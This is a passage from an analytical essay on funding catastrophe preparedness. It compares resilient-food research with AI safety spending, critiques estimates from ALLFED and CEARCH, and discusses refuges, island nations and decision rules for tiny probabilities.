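| | Survey version: ratio of food to AI safety | Runs in which food wins | Sandberg's version: ratio | Runs in which food wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3 | 93% |
| Average dollar | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |

These ratios divide one simulated average by another, and a few extreme runs can dominate an average. The ratios imply that the average for AI safety is at least as high as the 95th percentile of its own range. A likely cause is that the model draws the number of researchers from a bell curve with a 5 percent chance of falling below 90. An occasional run may therefore have almost nobody working on AI safety, which makes one more person look enormously valuable. Denkenberger and colleagues recognize that the ratios are sensitive to extremes and put more trust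 in the percentages. But an "84 percent confidence" means only that food research comes out ahead in 84 percent of the runs, without allowing for the chance that the model leaves something out.

The large ratios for the next dollar come from assuming diminishing returns, with benefit growing as the logarithm of total spending. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to 1 divided by the amount already spent. The published estimate of past spending is under $1 million, so the next dollar should be worth at least 100 times as much as the 100-millionth, though the published ratios imply a smaller gap. If total spending has since grown tenfold, the ratios of 400 and 100 drop to about 40 and 10.

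### What earlier AI would change

Several of the AI inputs are out of date. The paper assumed that spending on AI safety would eventually total $3 billion, and Denkenberger now expects much more. Under logarithmic returns, ten times as much spending would make the last dollar spent on AI safety a tenth as valuable, which favors spending on food. Raising the estimate of total AI risk from 5.4 to 20 percent would have the opposite effect, cutting every ratio in the table by almost three-quarters.

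The timing of advanced AI affects the food half too. The authors expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as people, either to destroy humanity or to provide far better ways of surviving a famine. Food research would lose most of its value in both cases. Forecasts of when such AI will arrive have moved much closer since 2022. Scaling the ratios for the 100-millionth dollar in proportion to the period of use gives:

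| Years in which food research is useful | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| As published (20 and 75) | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Sandberg's version reverses even if the research stays useful for 20 years, because it relied on a long period of use to offset a low estimate of the damage. The table holds everything else fixed, although earlier AI would also leave safety researchers less time. Denkenberger argues that nuclear war has become more likely each year since the paper's estimates, because of the war in Ukraine and the destabilizing effects of AI. A higher risk of war would restore some of the research's value.

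### What the evaluators said

In 2023 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked three specialists to assess the preprint *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Their reports accompany the preprint. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, scored it 40 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65, and Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgment, gave it 80.

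Bates objected most strongly to using AI safety as the benchmark. A ratio can be high because food research is good or because the model undervalues AI safety, and a reader can't tell which. Bates wanted a comparison with doing nothing. In a famine, companies could profit from any food they could produce cheaply, so some might develop resilient foods without a donor's help. That would reduce the share of harm that the donor's money averts.

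Bates also called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could mitigate some 40 percent of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. That sum covers research and planning but not the factories, raw materials and working supply lines that people would need after the war. Bates criticized the assumption of diminishing returns too, because if inventing a food costs $86 million, the first dollar alone achieves nothing.

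Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023), in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had raised it. They defended assuming diminishing returns, arguing that the money would pay for many separate pieces of work, some of them cheap. They also compared food research with an estimate of what Open Philanthropy's last dollar achieves against existential risk, and put food research at about 10,000 times that. Such a large gap should make a reader more suspicious of the estimate for food research, since it would mean that a large and well-staffed foundation had overlooked an extraordinary bargain.

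The authors had tested how easily their result reversed. For the next dollar, reversing it required pessimistic values for three inputs at once in the survey version and for five in Sandberg's. Bates pointed out that the pessimistic values came from ranges given by the same few people. If those people were overconfident, the true value of even one input could lie far outside its range. Hanea noted that nobody had tested other structures for the model. The authors replied that an earlier version had considered only the collapse of civilization without recovery, and that the current one includes more routes to long-term harm.

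### Buhl's estimate of pilot projects

Marie Buhl, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, spent 15 to 20 hours in 2022 estimating the value of pilot projects that would test how fast producers could scale up resilient foods. The result was $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point of existential risk averted, with a 70 percent range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The averages in the 2022 paper give less than $1 million for the same reduction. Setting the inputs side by side shows where the gap comes from:

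| | Survey version | Sandberg's version | Buhl (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major nuclear war in the period | 12% | 38% | 16% |
| Share of long-term potential lost | 42% | 7% | about 1% |
| Share of that loss averted | 30% | 20% | about 7% |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million | $55 million |
| Cost per 0.01 point (by multiplication) | $0.5 million | $0.8 million | about $50 million |

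Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how much a war would damage the long-term future. Buhl gave a major war only an 11 percent chance of causing nuclear winter and thought mainly about food shortages, while ALLFED's respondents may have been thinking of every kind of harm a war could do. The rest comes mostly from the share averted, because Buhl allowed for a good chance that the pilots would not lead governments to make strong plans.

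Multiplying Buhl's midpoints gives about $50 million, a fifth of the published figure. The simulation had such wide ranges that its result changed with every run and was sometimes negative. Buhl discarded the negative results and took the median of 11 others. An estimate this unstable can help identify which inputs matter, but it isn't reliable enough for a donor to choose between two projects whose figures differ tenfold.

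### Two estimates from CEARCH

CEARCH first studied a $23 million pilot of a single resilient food. It ignored the long-term future and counted only harm to people alive at the time:

98 billion DALYs lost in the disaster × 87% still avoidable after the time the pilot takes × 0.025% a year × 0.66% averted × 17 years ≈ 2.4 million DALYs

This works out at about $10 per DALY, or 14 times the cost-effectiveness of a GiveWell charity. CEARCH's estimate of the yearly chance of the disaster is 24 times lower than in the survey version of the 2022 paper, and its estimate of the share averted is 45 times lower. The share is low because CEARCH considered only one food and allowed for the chance that governments would ignore the results or that factories and trade would have collapsed.

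The average of 14 comes from a small number of very good outcomes. In CEARCH's simulation, the pilot had a 53 percent chance of being worse than a GiveWell charity and an 18 percent chance of being at least ten times better. A donor who cares only about expected value should still prefer the pilot if the model is right about those rare outcomes, but nobody can check that part of the model.

The project's estimated value depends heavily on how CEARCH combined three estimates of the chance that a large nuclear war would cause nuclear winter: 60 percent, 9 percent and 0.04 percent. CEARCH used 20 percent, close to the ordinary average. Vasco Grilo, whose argument about power laws was discussed earlier with asteroids, objected that an ordinary average gives almost no weight to the lowest estimate. He preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.6 percent from the same estimates and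 lowers the project's value from 14 times that of a GiveWell charity to 2.5 times. CEARCH replied that with only three estimates, two of them its own, a figure as low as 2 percent would imply unjustified confidence.

CEARCH's later estimate is higher, but it is for a different project. A $1 million campaign would persuade governments to plan for any sudden cooling, including after volcanic eruptions. The numbers in CEARCH's model and in the discussion of it multiply out as follows:

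24% chance of a policy breakthrough × 0.35% of the harm averted × 11.3 million DALYs a year × 25 years ≈ 240,000 DALYs

In this model, the project costs about $4 per DALY averted, which makes it 30 times as cost-effective as a GiveWell charity. Volcanoes are the main source of risk, and most of the harm comes from mild and moderate cooling. In those disasters, governments could prevent famine by keeping trade open, wasting less food and giving people the grain that now feeds animals.

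Resilient foods contribute very little to the result. Grilo calculated from the model that a breakthrough would avert less than 1 percent as many deaths if it worked through resilient foods alone. The campaign would then be worth about 0.3 times as much as a GiveWell charity. ALLFED objected to several inputs, arguing that nuclear war is more likely and would produce more soot than CEARCH assumed. It also argued that new foods could matter in milder disasters, because a 1 percent drop in food supply raises prices by about 7 percent. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since ALLFED counts moving crops to warmer places and planting more land as resilient foods, while CEARCH treats them separately.

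Grilo lowered the 30 times to about 4 with three adjustments:

| Adjustment | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths in mild cooling | 0.51 |
| Food security improves faster without the campaign | 0.74 |
| Further scrutiny would lower the estimate | 0.33 |

To adjust the death estimate, Grilo used the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which he estimated killed about 0.2 percent of Europeans. CEARCH's assumptions would have predicted about 3 percent. CEARCH answered that few people in 1815 depended on imported food, while many do now and would starve if exporters closed their borders. For a mild cooling, it gives an 18 percent chance that trade stops and 3 percent of humanity dies, and a 2 percent chance that countries also fail to adapt and 6 percent die. Together these come to more than 50 million expected deaths, so much of the estimate depends on how governments would behave in a food panic on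 a scale nobody has observed.

Grilo based his largest cut on how CEARCH's estimate had already changed, not on evidence about food. The estimate had fallen to about a tenth of its original size while he reviewed it, and he guessed that it would fall by another two-thirds. Without that guess, he would have estimated the project to be about 12 times as cost-effective as a GiveWell charity.

### The optimizer's curse

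*The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), by James Smith and Robert Winkler, gives a general reason to expect such falls. It shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose three projects are equally good, and the error in each estimate follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With ten projects, it will be too high by 1.54.

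Errors in estimates like these are better measured as multiples. If a typical error is a factor of ten, the best-looking of ten equally good projects will typically look about 35 times as good as it is (10^1.54). CEARCH started with 588 possible causes, so this one probably stood out partly because of errors in its favor. CEARCH expected its pilot estimate to fall for the same reason.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which is a judgment of how good such projects usually are. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for the same correction in charity in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). If both the prior and the error follow bell curves, the corrected value is

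w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

where w = (spread of prior)² / [(spread of prior)² + (size of error)²]

A rough estimate should therefore get less weight than a precise one. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has a standard error of X. The corrected value is X / (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for an estimate of 1 but only 0.01 for an estimate of 100. In this case, a project with a larger estimated benefit deserves less money, because the error grows with the estimate.

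For multiples, the same formula works with logarithms. Take CEARCH's 30 times a GiveWell charity, which has a base-10 logarithm of 1.48. Suppose that catastrophe projects are typically about as good as a GiveWell charity, so the prior is centered on 1 times, whose logarithm is 0. If projects typically differ from that by a factor of 3, the spread is 0.48. If the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 10, the error is 1. Then

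w = 0.48² / (0.48² + 1²) = 0.19

and the corrected logarithm is 0.19 × 1.48 = 0.28, or about 1.9 times a GiveWell charity. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Typical error in the estimate | Projects typically differ by a factor of 3 | By a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 5.5 times | 16 times |
| Factor of 10 | 1.9 times | 5.5 times |
| Factor of 30 | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |

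These figures are medians, but expected-value reasoning needs averages, which are higher because the largest multiples pull them up. Where the table lists a median of 1.9, the average is about 3. With a factor of 10 in both places, the median is 5.5 and the average is about 21. The wide prior is more generous than its median suggests, because it makes the median project as good as a GiveWell charity but the average project 14 times as good.

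The main objection to this method is that the prior is a guess, because there is no record of how well famine plans work after nuclear wars. A skeptic can base the prior on ordinary charities, most of which are much worse than GiveWell's choices, while a supporter can answer that unusually good projects are likely to remain unfunded when the problem is neglected. The choice between ordinary numbers and logarithms also matters, because on a log scale a higher estimate with the same proportional error always leads to a higher corrected value. Shrinkage doesn't settle the argument, but an analyst who doesn't use it is in effect assuming either that the estimate has no error or that projects vary without limit. Both assumptions are harder to defend than any entry in the table.

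### Could a food plan make war more likely?

Shrinkage on a log scale can bring an estimate close to zero but never below it, so it can't show that a food plan would do net harm, as it could if it made nuclear war more likely. Economists use the term moral hazard for people taking more risks when they are protected from the consequences. Many of the scientists who predict nuclear winter believe that it discourages a first strike, because the attacker's own people would starve even if the enemy never fired back. According to Ross, they call this "self-assured destruction." A credible plan to feed the attacker's population would weaken that deterrent.

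Denkenberger and colleagues estimate the effect of moral hazard from what happened in the 1980s. Studies of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a war from hundreds of millions to billions, roughly tenfold. Nuclear arsenals then shrank by about 20 percent before the Cold War ended, and Mikhail Gorbachev cited the studies as one reason. Since countries would give up their least useful warheads first, they assume that potential damage fell by only 10 percent. Dividing that by a 1,000 percent rise in expected harm gives an elasticity of 0.01, so they put the loss from moral hazard at about 1 percent of the project's benefit. To allow for uncertainty, the survey version uses an average of 4 percent. Sandberg uses 0.4 percent because the Soviet Union was also running out of money, which gave it another reason to cut its arsenal.

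Simple percentages are a poor measure of a tenfold change. Logarithms treat a rise and a fall of the same proportion alike, and they give an elasticity of 0.046, close to the survey version's figure. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the size of arsenals as a proxy for the chance that somebody uses them. The model also deducts moral hazard as a small percentage of the benefit, so the project's estimated net effect can never be harmful. The side effects of the 1976 flu vaccine show why a harm like this needs its own term.

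If a plan averts a share m of the harm from a war but raises the chance of war by a fraction h, the two effects cancel when

h = m / (1 − m)

If the project averts 30 percent, as in the survey version, the chance of war would have to rise by 43 percent to cancel the benefit, for example from 0.6 to 0.86 percent a year. If it averts 0.66 percent, as with CEARCH's single pilot, a rise of 0.66 percent would be enough, from 0.6 to 0.604 percent. Both true thresholds are lower, because food can't prevent deaths from the explosions. Moral hazard is therefore a much greater concern for a modest project than for an ambitious one, provided that both change leaders' behavior equally. A small pilot probably wouldn't affect a decision to go to war, but if it did, nobody could detect an effect of 0.66 percent.

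CEARCH also mentions the risk that a rival could mistake a country's food plan for preparation for war. It considers both risks unlikely for plans that address food shortages in general, and some of the experts it consulted advised presenting the work to governments that way.

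## Refuges: a tiny chance of saving a very large future

A refuge is a shelter or prepared island where a small group could survive a disaster that kills almost everyone else, and then rebuild. A food plan for a nuclear winter, by contrast, would aim to feed billions of people. A refuge is an extremely expensive way to save its occupants' lives, so its supporters base their case mainly on the benefit to future generations. They multiply a very small probability by a very large severity, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone should act on the result.

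### Proposals and prices

In *Existential Risks*, Jebari (2014) proposes remote underground refuges for about 150 people each, mostly aged 18 to 40. Residents would grow food indoors and get power from a small nuclear reactor, and each refuge could stay sealed for decades. Someone would have to live there at all times, because a microbe with a long incubation period could infect people before they reached an empty shelter. Governments would draft the residents by lottery, like jurors, and replace them every year or so.

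Jebari compares the cost of a refuge to that of a missile submarine, which carries a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion, but allows that a refuge might cost ten times as much. He roughly estimates that a Moon colony for 80 people would cost $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year.

Many shelters already exist for other purposes. Switzerland has bunkers for its whole population, with food for four and a half months, according to Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). An American company called SAFE has announced a $300 million complex for 625 wealthy clients, or $480,000 per place, which it planned to open in 2026 (Newsweek, *Luxury 'doomsday bunker' for ultrarich unveiled by US firm*). Neither is the permanently staffed refuge that Jebari describes.

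In *Last Line of Defense*, Horn proposes a much cheaper design, an inflatable plastic room that stands inside a garage or warehouse, with filtered air pumped in. Horn has started a company to build it. Horn is most worried about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize.

The filters would have to let through fewer than one microbe in 10^14 to keep the chance that even one gets in during a year down to 1 percent. Horn assumes 10 million microbes in every cubic meter of outside air, as in the worst dust storms, so the air for four people would carry up to about 10^12 microbes a year. Filters that the Los Alamos laboratory tested in series let through one particle in 10^12 on average and one in 10^10 at worst. At those rates, between 1 and 100 microbes would get in each year, and Horn assumes that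 a single one could kill everyone inside. Horn expects that better filtering can meet the requirement.

The materials for a six-person shelter, including power, food and protective suits, cost $46,400, or about $7,700 per person. If the shelter always worked and averting a death is worth $14.2 million, a place would be worth buying if the chance of disaster were above about 0.05 percent. But even if the disaster were certain, a donor could save a life for less with malaria nets, at $5,500.

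### When a refuge decides the outcome

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet on three things. A global catastrophe has to happen, the people inside have to survive it, and they have to be able to help civilization recover when nobody outside could. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance over the refuge's lifetime of a disaster that leaves no group outside able to recover, a 10 percent chance that such a disaster spares the people inside, and a 10 percent chance that they then rebuild. The chance that the refuge is decisive is

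0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

The second factor is easy to overestimate. A bunker might protect its occupants in 90 percent of global disasters but in far fewer of those that kill everyone else, which are the ones that matter here. Anything that reaches submarine crews and remote tribes has a good chance of reaching the bunker too.

Beckstead goes through the proposed catastrophes and finds few that fit:

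| Type of disaster | Examples | Why a refuge would rarely be decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Hostile AI, self-replicating nanotechnology | The people inside die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Plenty of people survive outside |
| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, a nearby supernova | The survivors have no good world to return to |
| Loss of food | Nuclear winter, huge eruptions | Some groups outside would probably find or seize enough food |
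| Death of everyone exposed | Engineered pandemics, bombs that spread radioactive cobalt | Isolated peoples might escape a pandemic, and nobody is known to have built a cobalt bomb |

More than 100 peoples remain largely uncontacted, and if they survived a pandemic, humanity would not be extinct. They might never build an industrial society, though, so a refuge could still help by preserving technical knowledge. Beckstead also sees some promise in having people, food and skills together in one place, since scattered survivors might struggle to organize. But he guesses that ordinary work on disease control, nuclear security and emergency food would do more.

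Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* reaches a similar conclusion and names an engineered pandemic as the only risk for which shelters seem fairly likely to help. It draws on Beckstead's work, so it adds little independent support.

Jebari argues mainly that refuges could protect against disasters nobody has thought of. Engineers similarly add barriers, such as lifeboats, without knowing exactly what will go wrong. Beckstead replies that unforeseen disasters, like the known ones, would probably be either too destructive or not destructive enough for a refuge to be decisive. This is a reasonable default, but it extrapolates from a list of known threats to unknown ones. Jebari's argument gives a reason to think the chance of a refuge being decisive is above zero, but no way to estimate it.

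### Whole islands as refuges

An island nation already has farms, hospitals and millions of people. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states as places where humanity might survive. A later analysis, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, scored candidates from 0 to 1 and ranked Australia first (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58).

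To estimate the effects of a nuclear winter, Boyd and Wilson then reduced each island's food production by the losses that a crop model predicts after 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere. Of the 38 islands in the data, five could still produce the 2,200 kilocalories per person per day that people need to avoid losing weight. In the first version of the analysis, Australia would produce about 9,500, New Zealand 4,000, Iceland 3,500, Vanuatu 3,100 and the Solomon Islands 2,900. Australia could feed another 85 million people.

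This weakens the case for bunkers in a nuclear winter, because a hundred people underground add little to humanity's chances if millions survive in Australia. But Boyd and Wilson warn that survivors with enough food could still fail to maintain an industrial society. New Zealand imports fuel and many machine parts. Without trade, it could gradually lose its transport, electricity and communications, and end up farming much as people did in the 18th century. Boyd and Wilson recommend planning for a long period without trade, which would also help in milder crises.

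No island is safe from every catastrophe. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents, finds that Australia is resilient to the widest range but still depends on international trade. The features that help also conflict with one another. For example, isolation keeps out a disease but makes it harder to get spare parts.

### How many future people count

Suppose a refuge costs $100 million, holds 100 people and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being decisive. These are invented figures, and Jebari's design would cost at least 20 times as much. The cost per life depends almost entirely on who counts:

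| Lives that count | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 occupants | 0.001 | $100 billion |
| 1 million future people | 10 | $10 million |
| 10 billion future people | 100,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 billion people at a time for 1.6 million years | 2 billion | 5 cents |

The last row uses the figures for the future from Matheny's asteroid calculation and assumes 80-year lives. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the refuge breaks even at about 700,000 future people. To match malaria nets at $5,500 per life, it needs about 1.8 billion. Someone who counts only people alive today should reject the refuge, even if the estimated probability is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

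Saving occupants in less severe disasters adds little to the refuge's expected value. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the refuge saves all 100 occupants in a disaster that others survive, it saves one more life in expectation, at a cost of $100 million.

The case for an island plan depends less on future generations. If New Zealand spent $100 million on fuel stores and spare parts, and this had a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving 5 million residents, it would save 50 lives in expectation. At $2 million per life, the plan passes the usual government cost-benefit test without counting any future people.

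Philosophers disagree about whether failing to bring happy people into existence is a loss. If it is not, extinction is terrible mainly because of the deaths, and killing everyone is only slightly worse than killing 99 percent. Jebari, following Derek Parfit, thinks it is far worse, because all future generations depend on the last 1 percent.

Public opinion about extinction depends on how the question is asked. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 percent when researchers asked people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

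### If later centuries are just as dangerous

Even if every future person counts, the value of surviving this century depends on how many future people there are likely to be. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think humanity faces a high risk of extinction should expect a short future, which makes surviving this century less valuable.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then

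v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) / r

If humanity does survive this century, the expected value, including this century, is v / r. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, so it is worth

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

If the risk is 20 percent in every century, a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, and the result is the same for any other constant risk. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, because humanity faces the same danger in the next.

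For a refuge, the danger in later centuries matters even more, because 100 people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth. The next table uses the invented $100 million refuge and assumes that 10 billion people live in each century once the population has recovered. The last column assumes that recovery takes 2,000 years and counts nobody born before then.

| Risk of extinction per century | Cost per life if the population recovers at once | If recovery takes 2,000 years |
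|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 | $17,000 |
| 1% | $10 | $12 |
| 0.01% | 10 cents | 10 cents |

If the survivors face a 20 percent risk of extinction each century, they have only a 1.2 percent chance of lasting 2,000 years. The refuge then costs more per life saved than malaria nets, even when the estimate counts every future person. The 20 percent figure may be too pessimistic, since a few farmers could not build the weapons that cause much of today's risk, but they would be more vulnerable to famine and disease.

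Many people who work on extinction risk think that the danger is high now but will fall sharply, perhaps because humanity becomes wiser or settles other planets. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and doubts the arguments for it. Whether it is true greatly affects how much a project is worth. Suppose this century's risk is 20 percent and a project removes a tenth of it. If the risk stays at 20 percent in later centuries, the project is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk falls to 0.01 percent per century right after this one, the project is worth 200 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the figure drops to about three. The largest estimates therefore hold only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe.

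Later centuries could also be more valuable, for example if the population grows. If the value of each century rises in a straight line (v, 2v, 3v and so on), the project is worth f × v / r. At a constant 20 percent risk, the project is worth half of the first century's value, which is five times as much as before but still modest.

### Should a tiny chance ever win?

If the future is large enough, almost any chance of saving it has a high expected value. Nick Bostrom has estimated that civilization could eventually support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. A refuge with a 1-in-10^30 chance of saving such a future would save an expected 10^22 lives, more than any project that helps people today. Weitzman's dismal theorem raises a similar problem in economics, where unlikely catastrophes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis.

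*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts this kind of conclusion. Fanaticism is the view that any certain good is worth giving up for any chance above zero of another good, if that other good is large enough. Wilkinson mainly argues from a series of trades, in each of which it seems right to accept a slightly lower chance of success for a much larger prize. Anyone who accepts every such trade, and who agrees that if A is better than B and B is better than C then A is better than C, ends up preferring a minute chance of an enormous prize to a certain smaller one. An unwelcome implication of fanaticism is that people should let others die for the sake of projects that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

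Nick Beckstead, who wrote the skeptical paper on refuges, and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid a bad result in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose someone is certain to live one more happy year. They can trade this for a 99.9 percent chance of ten happy years, with death now if they lose. They can then keep trading, each time multiplying the chance by 0.999 and the years by ten. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the person has only a 0.999^50,000 chance, or about 2 in 10^22, of living 10^50,000 happy years, and otherwise dies now.

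Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three flaws. A reckless theory implies that one should make all the trades. A timid theory implies that at some point it is acceptable to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Under a nontransitive theory, each trade is worth making, but the last ticket is not better than the first. Their argument is powerful because it needs few assumptions, but it does not settle which flaw to accept. A timid donor could refuse to fund a refuge on the grounds that trillions more future people add almost nothing to the value of billions, but would also have to refuse some very good bets.

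Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton (2019) defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that a person lives only once and will probably never see a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble succeed, which weakens the usual case for maximizing expected value, that it works out well over many choices. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The refuge's 1-in-100,000 chance is 20 billion times as high, so he would not ignore it.

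Petra Kosonen's *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* shows that any such threshold can lead a donor to pay fees and gain nothing. Suppose a donor ignores chances below 1 in a million. Given a choice between saving ten lives for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million, the donor takes the gamble. Now suppose the donor starts with the gamble, but both options depend on first winning a 1-in-10,000 lottery. Before the draw, the gamble has a 1-in-10-million chance of success, which the donor ignores, so the donor pays a small fee to switch to saving ten lives. If the donor wins the lottery, the gamble again has a 1-in-1,000 chance, so the donor pays a second fee to switch back to it.

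Whether a project passes a threshold also depends on how people divide it up. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the refuge as a whole is worth considering, but a donor who pays for 1 percent of it adds only a 1-in-10-million chance of success and should ignore that. If 100 donors reason this way, nobody builds the refuge, even though all of them think it is worth building. In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat the case for protecting future generations, partly because the chance of success is not so small when people act together.

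In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes that people should never choose a stochastically dominated option, a weaker rule than maximizing expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. On its own, the rule settles very few choices. Suppose a donor with $100 million can either save 18,000 people with malaria nets or build the refuge, which might save 10 billion future people. The nets are more likely to save at least one person, and the refuge is more likely to save at least a million, so neither option dominates.

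But a donor who cares about the total value in the world does not know what that total is. Tarsney shows that enough of this background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value dominant. Suppose the donor's uncertainty about everything else follows a curve that falls by the same proportion with each equal step away from its peak, and s is the distance over which it falls to 37 percent. Measured in lives, the refuge then dominates the nets if, roughly,

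1/100,000 × (1 − e^(−10 billion / s)) > 18,000 / s

This holds once s exceeds about 1.8 billion lives. If the refuge's chance of success were one in a billion, s would have to exceed 18 trillion lives, however many future people were at stake. Tarsney's rule can therefore require donors to fund ordinary risky projects while leaving them free to refuse extreme long shots.

The main drawback is that a donor's duty depends on how unsure they are about things they can't affect, such as how much life there is in other galaxies. It also depends on the shape of that uncertainty. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, which has thinner tails, the refuge never dominates, no matter how wide the curve is. Where dominance fails, the rule permits almost any attitude to risk, including extreme caution.

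### When the calculation itself may be wrong

These debates take the probabilities as given, but very small estimates are rarely trustworthy. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A published estimate is usually only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. When that chance is tiny, the second half of the formula can be far larger. Experts sometimes rely on unsound arguments. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react.

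Vasco Grilo's estimate of the risk that nuclear war causes human extinction is a good test case. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, he starts with three factors:

1.31% a year that someone uses a nuclear weapon × 4.22% that the world then can't produce enough food × 1 in a million that this causes extinction = 5.53 × 10^-10

The first factor comes from a forecasting website, the second from a Monte Carlo model of soot and crops, and the third from his own judgment. He then combines the result with an estimate of 6.36 × 10^-14 from the history of war deaths by taking the square root of their product. This gives 5.93 × 10^-12 a year, or about 1 in 170 billion.

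To apply the formula, we need the risk if Grilo's argument is unsound. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, or roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. His estimate includes a permanent collapse of civilization, which makes it high for extinction alone, so the table also uses a figure 1,000 times lower.

| Chance the argument is unsound | Yearly risk if it is unsound | Overall yearly risk | Compared with Grilo's estimate |
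|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1.6 × 10^-11 | 2.7 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^-8 | 1,700 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1.0 × 10^-9 | 170 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 170,000 times |

With Ord's figure as the fallback, Grilo's estimate makes up most of the total only if his argument has less than about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of being unsound. That is far too much confidence in an argument when one of its three factors is a guess. The way he combines his two estimates also matters. If each has a 50 percent chance of being right, the formula gives their ordinary average, 2.8 × 10^-10, which is 47 times his figure.

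Grilo agrees that readers should be skeptical when a model produces such a low risk. He replies that unknown errors could also mean his estimate is too high, and that best guesses about extreme risks usually fall as people study them. But correcting an overestimate can lower the yearly risk by at most 5.93 × 10^-12, while correcting an underestimate can raise it by thousands of times that amount. Still, the formula does not show that the risk is high. If the history of war deaths is the best fallback, the overall risk remains very low.

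Uncertainty about the argument does not strengthen the case for a refuge in the same way. If the reasoning behind its 1-in-100,000 chance of being decisive is wrong, the true chance could be higher, but it could also be zero. A 50 percent chance that it is zero doubles the expected cost per life saved. Supporters therefore can't justify a particular bunker just by saying that nobody can rule out a disaster in which it would help.

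### Paying what citizens are willing to pay

Shulman and Thornley offer governments a way to decide on refuges without settling how much future people matter. They call refuges "pure longtermist goods," meaning things that do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They think governments should fund them, but only as far as citizens are willing to pay.

The US government has counted what people would pay on moral grounds before. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. By the same reasoning, if 330 million Americans would each pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year. That would cover Jebari's refuge in about 15 months at his lower price, or 12 years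 at ten times that price.

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, but they do not want governments to go beyond this limit. A government that gave future generations full weight might have to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not keep it in office. They think people who care especially about the far future should try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay more, rather than press the government to ignore what those citizens want. They expect this to sacrifice little safety, because the first few refuges would probably provide most of the benefit.

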